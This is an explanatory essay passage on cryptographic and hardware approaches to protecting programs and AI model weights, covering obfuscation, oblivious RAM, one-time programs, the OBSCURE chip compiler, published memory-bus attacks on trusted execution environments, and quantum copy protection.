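*OML* (2024) proposes a cryptographic restriction. Anyone could download the model, but it would give good answers only to users with a *permission string* from the owner. In the simplest version, the owner puts a program in front of the model that checks the string with a public key. Because the model itself is unprotected, an attacker can delete the check, just as they could delete a serial-number check from ordinary software.

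The owner can make this harder by obfuscating the model and the check together. *OML* lists practical techniques such as renaming the model's parts, disguising its structure and inserting extra layers. These are simple and don't slow the model down too much, but according to the paper they only reduce the chance of theft.

iO wouldn't immediately solve this if the permission strings were digital signatures, because the owner would have the same problem as the photo-editor vendor with signed licenses. As in that case, the owner could replace the signatures with a fixed list of long random keys. People without a key could then learn nothing from the model hidden in the program. But nobody can run iO on a program this large.

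A permission string also controls who uses the model, but a refusal rule has to control what they use it for. A customer whose string works for all requests can make forbidden ones too, and only the model's own refusals can stop them. The owner could instead issue a separate string for each request and withhold it for forbidden ones, but would then have to read every request and keep a server running to issue the strings. The customer would lose the privacy and independence of a downloaded model.

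Rosati and colleagues suggest functional encryption, which in principle would let the developer encrypt the weights and give out keys only for permitted computations. However, functional encryption is also what makes Diamond iO so slow, so using it doesn't avoid the heavy computation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls research on mathematically verifiable security boundaries promising for open-weight models, but as of November 2026 nobody had demonstrated them on a frontier-scale model.

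## A program with one part in protected hardware

Suppose the photo-editor vendor sends each customer the program along with a small chip, like the one in a bank card, that contains a secret key. The customer can send the chip requests and read its answers but can't look inside it or change it. With such a *tamper-proof* chip, virtual black-box (VBB) security is possible for every program, although the 2001 theorem rules it out for software alone.

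The 2001 proof depends on running one program on the code of another. When some of a program's steps happen inside a protected chip, the file on the customer's disk is only part of the program. To run another program on the complete code, the customer would have to write out everything the chip does, including its key.

The guarantee lasts only as long as the key stays in the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can decrypt the file and read the original program.

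### Hiding the pattern of memory access

Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky worked on this idea long before 2001 and combined their results in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (1996). Their protected part is a processor with a key and very little memory. The program and its data are stored encrypted in ordinary memory. The processor fetches one item at a time, decrypts it, computes with it and encrypts the result before storing it.

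The holder can still see which memory addresses the processor uses. If a program looks up a customer in a sorted list, for example, the addresses show roughly where in the list the customer is. Goldreich and Ostrovsky therefore designed *oblivious RAM*, a way of using memory in which the addresses reveal nothing.

In the simplest version, for a memory of a million words, the processor adds 1,000 dummy words, shuffles everything into a secret order and sets aside a "shelter" with 1,000 places. For each access, it reads the whole shelter. If the word it needs isn't there, it fetches the word from the shuffled memory and puts it in the shelter. Otherwise, it fetches an unused dummy. It shuffles everything again after 1,000 accesses, and between shuffles the holder never sees it fetch from the same place twice.

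This makes every access require more than 1,000 reads. A layered version reduces the extra work to about the cube of the logarithm of the running time. If one-way functions exist, the holder then learns only the program's outputs, its running time and the amount of memory it uses.

A holder can also tamper with the memory, for instance by restoring an old encrypted value after the processor has replaced it. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's processor detects this because it tags each value with the number of times it has written to that value's address, and it can always compute the current count.

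### Programs that run once

An obfuscated demo can't enforce a limit of ten free exports, because the user can restore a saved copy. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum solved this with very simple hardware tokens. Each token stores two strings. The holder chooses one, and the token outputs it and erases the other.

The software part is a *garbled circuit*, which Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. For every wire in the circuit, the vendor picks two random strings, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. For every gate, the vendor publishes a table of four encrypted rows in random order. Each row contains a string for the gate's output wire, and decrypting the row requires one particular string from each of the gate's two input wires. Somebody with one string for each of the circuit's input wires can decrypt only one row of each table. They can work through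 the circuit gate by gate without learning which strings mean 0 or 1, except at the output wires, whose meanings the vendor publishes.

The vendor puts the two strings for each input bit into a token. Once the holder has chosen an input, the strings that input doesn't use are gone. The holder can easily copy the remaining tables but can't run them on another input.

A four-digit PIN fits into 14 bits, so a PIN check that allows three guesses needs 3 × 14 = 42 tokens. The tokens restore the lockout that a bank loses when it hands out an obfuscated check. A photo editor would be much harder to protect, because each export of a million-bit picture would use up a million tokens.

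In 2012, Mihir Bellare, Viet Tung Hoang and Phillip Rogaway found a gap in the 2008 security proof. Ordinary garbled circuits are proven secure only if the holder picks the input before seeing the tables, but the holder of a one-time program sees the tables first. The three researchers also gave constructions that are secure in this situation.

### One design step by step

Tokens that erase strings need working memory and run out with use. In 2010, Vipul Goyal and four co-authors showed that a reusable chip that stores only its keys is enough for VBB security. *OBSCURE* (Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) turned the theoretical design from Goyal's group into a compiler for programs in a subset of C.

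The vendor prepares the program in three steps.

1. The compiler cuts the program into numbered batches of simple operations, up to 32 per batch for the smallest version of the chip. It notes which earlier results each batch takes as inputs.
2. It encrypts the operations in each batch with a new random key K. It also adds an authentication tag, a code that nobody can compute without K, which covers the operations, the batch's number and its list of inputs.
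3. It encrypts K with the chip's public key, puts the result in the file's header and destroys its own copy of K.

Running the program takes three kinds of request to the chip.

1. The customer's computer sends the header and a hash of the input. The chip hashes the two together to get an *execution identity*, which is different for every input. It decrypts K and returns it encrypted under a secret key of its own.
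2. The computer sends the input. The chip checks that it matches the hash and returns each piece in encrypted form, with a tag that records the piece's position and the execution identity.
3. For each batch, the computer sends the encrypted operations and the encrypted inputs. The chip checks that nobody has altered the batch, that each input comes from the position the batch names, and that all of them have the same execution identity. It then decrypts everything, does the calculation and returns the results encrypted. It returns readable results only if the vendor marked the batch as part of the program's output.

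Without these checks, a customer could reuse a result from an earlier run. Suppose one batch compares the license key a customer enters with the right one and produces an encrypted 1 if they match, and a later batch exports the picture if it receives a 1. A customer who borrows a valid key could save the encrypted 1 and try to use it again after giving the key back. The chip rejects it because entering a different key changes the input and therefore the execution identity.

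The customer sees encrypted blocks, the final output and how results move between batches. This is acceptable if the vendor only wants to hide a key or a network's weights. To hide the program's structure too, the compiler arranges the batches in rows of equal length and puts a switching network between each row and the next. This network can carry any result to any place in the next row. The switch settings are also encrypted, so the customer learns only the length and number of the rows.

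Mercadier and colleagues prove that this second version is VBB secure if the chip is tamper-proof. They otherwise need only ordinary encryption, authentication tags and a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. An attacker's advantage over someone with black-box access is at most the sum of the chances of breaking these components, with one counted twice. The design doesn't need pairings, multilinear maps or the new assumptions behind the lattice obfuscators.

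The design can also protect a buyer's mark. In one of the test programs, each customer gets a number and a copy of a decryption program that contains a second, secret tracing key. The program also decrypts every message with the tracing key and reads the result as a number. If that number is smaller than the customer's, the program flips one bit of its answer. With 1,000 customers, this affects fewer than 1,000 of the 2^128 possible messages, so nobody hits one by accident. The vendor, who knows the tracing key, can construct messages that it decrypts to 0, 1, 2 and so on. Customer 7's copy gives wrong answers for the messages numbered 0 to 6 and correct ones from 7 onward.

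### The cost in time

Mercadier and colleagues tested their system with a software version of the chip and estimated how fast a common 120-megahertz microcontroller would be. Their estimate for the smallest chip was 600 batches a second. The times in the last column are their batch counts divided by that speed.

| Program | Time with only the operations and constants hidden | Batches with the structure hidden too | Time with the structure hidden too |
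|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 0.5 seconds | 12,000 | 20 seconds |
| AES decryption with a buyer's mark | 1.0 second | 37,000 | 1 minute |
| Sum of 1,000 numbers, added one after another | – | 520,000 | 14 minutes |
| Sum of 1,000 numbers, added in groups | – | 28,000 | 47 seconds |
| Neural network that reads a handwritten digit | 37 seconds | – | – |

An unprotected version of AES takes about 13 microseconds on the same microcontroller, so even the weaker protection makes it more than 30,000 times slower. That is still fast enough to be practical for unlocking a file. The two sums show how much the speed depends on how the programmer writes the code, since a long chain of additions needs many rows, each followed by a switching network.

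The neural network has about 150,000 weights. At the same rate, a language model with seven billion weights would need about 20 days to produce a single token. The chip would have to be millions of times faster to make a chatbot usable.

The slowness has one advantage, which is that it limits how fast an attacker can guess a PIN. This chip can't count wrong guesses, because it stores nothing between requests, but the attacker needs it to check each guess. If a check took half a second, trying all 10,000 PINs would take 83 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

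### Attacks on the chips in use

For large programs, companies use *trusted execution environments*, protected areas within a server's main processor. Intel's are called SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has a similar system for graphics processors. The processor encrypts whatever it stores in the server's memory, so even the server's operator shouldn't be able to read it. It can also sign a report about the software it has started. A developer could send a customer encrypted model weights and release the key only to a machine with a satisfactory report.

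Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken these systems with cheap devices that sit between the processor and its memory. One of the first, Battering RAM, works on servers with an older type of memory. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built it, and the university put its cost at less than 50 euros.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked servers that use DDR5, the current type of memory. They built equipment to read the memory traffic from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. This let them recover, from the encrypted traffic, the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports. An attacker with this key can forge reports for an unprotected machine. They also passed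 Nvidia's check while running programs on unprotected graphics processors. A developer who relied on these reports could therefore send the decryption key for the model weights to an attacker.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that works against both Intel's and AMD's systems. It prevents the processor from overwriting old data, so the processor later reads that data as if it were new. This works because the processor checks that its memory is properly encrypted but not that it is up to date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could read another customer's protected memory in the default mode and forge a report even in the stronger mode. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs a few minutes with the machine to install the device.

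Goldreich and Ostrovsky's processor would have detected the old data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier chips for personal computers also had stronger memory encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption so that it could cover a terabyte.

The manufacturers don't dispute that the attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD has since fixed another attack that requires physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also calls that attack out of scope. In November 2026, AMD announced a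 separate line of chips designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its buildings, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to send model weights to a customer's own server, because that customer has all the physical access these attacks need. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of these systems now check that a machine is in a trusted data center. The developer then depends on the data center's staff, much as if the model had stayed on a server the developer trusts.

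These attacks don't carry over directly to the chip in OBSCURE. It needs less than 1.3 kilobytes of working memory, which fits inside the chip. Each encrypted value also has its own position, which the program fills only once per run, so an attacker has no older version to put back. But in 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he had extracted secrets from a small Infineon security chip with laboratory equipment. This took far more skill and money than an attack with $159 worth of parts, but an attacker who succeeds once can publish the decrypted program for everyone.

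### Copy protection with quantum states

Quantum physics offers a way to prevent copying without trusting a chip, because no physical process can duplicate an unknown quantum state. In 2009 Scott Aaronson proposed *quantum copy protection*, in which the vendor delivers a program as a quantum state that the customer can run but can't turn into two working programs.

In the security test, a pirate receives the quantum program and divides whatever they make from it between two accomplices, who can't communicate afterwards. Each accomplice then gets a separate challenge, such as working out which of two messages an encrypted text contains. The pirate can always give the original program to one accomplice and let the other guess, so both succeed half the time. The scheme is secure if no efficient pirate does noticeably better.

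Copy protection can't work for learnable functions such as the insurer's premium formula, because a customer can work out the function by querying the program, then write an ordinary program that computes it and copy that. Aaronson showed that every function that can't be learned from queries could be protected if everyone had access to a certain idealized quantum device. But in *Secure Software Leasing* (2021), Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa proved that some of these functions can't be protected without such a device, assuming that learning with errors (LWE) is hard for quantum computers and that a suitable form of homomorphic encryption for quantum programs exists.

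The counterexample is based on the 2001 program. It gives out a secret input α in encrypted form, along with a compute-and-compare program that unlocks the remaining secrets when it receives an encryption of the matching output β. The customer runs the quantum program on the encrypted α and gets an encrypted β, which unlocks everything needed to write an ordinary version of the program. That version consists of bits, so anyone can copy it even though nobody can copy the quantum state.

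The positive results cover particular kinds of cryptographic program. Çakan and Goyal's theorem in *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) applies only to programs for which someone can write a restricted version that still answers all inputs unrelated to a given challenge but doesn't help with the challenge itself. A pseudorandom function with a punctured key has this property. The theorem doesn't cover photo editors or language models.

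The construction also needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) that resists quantum computers, and nobody knows how to build that from well-founded assumptions. The customer would need a quantum computer and would have to keep the program's quantum state intact for as long as they wanted to use it. Even then, they could run their one copy as an online service for any number of other people.
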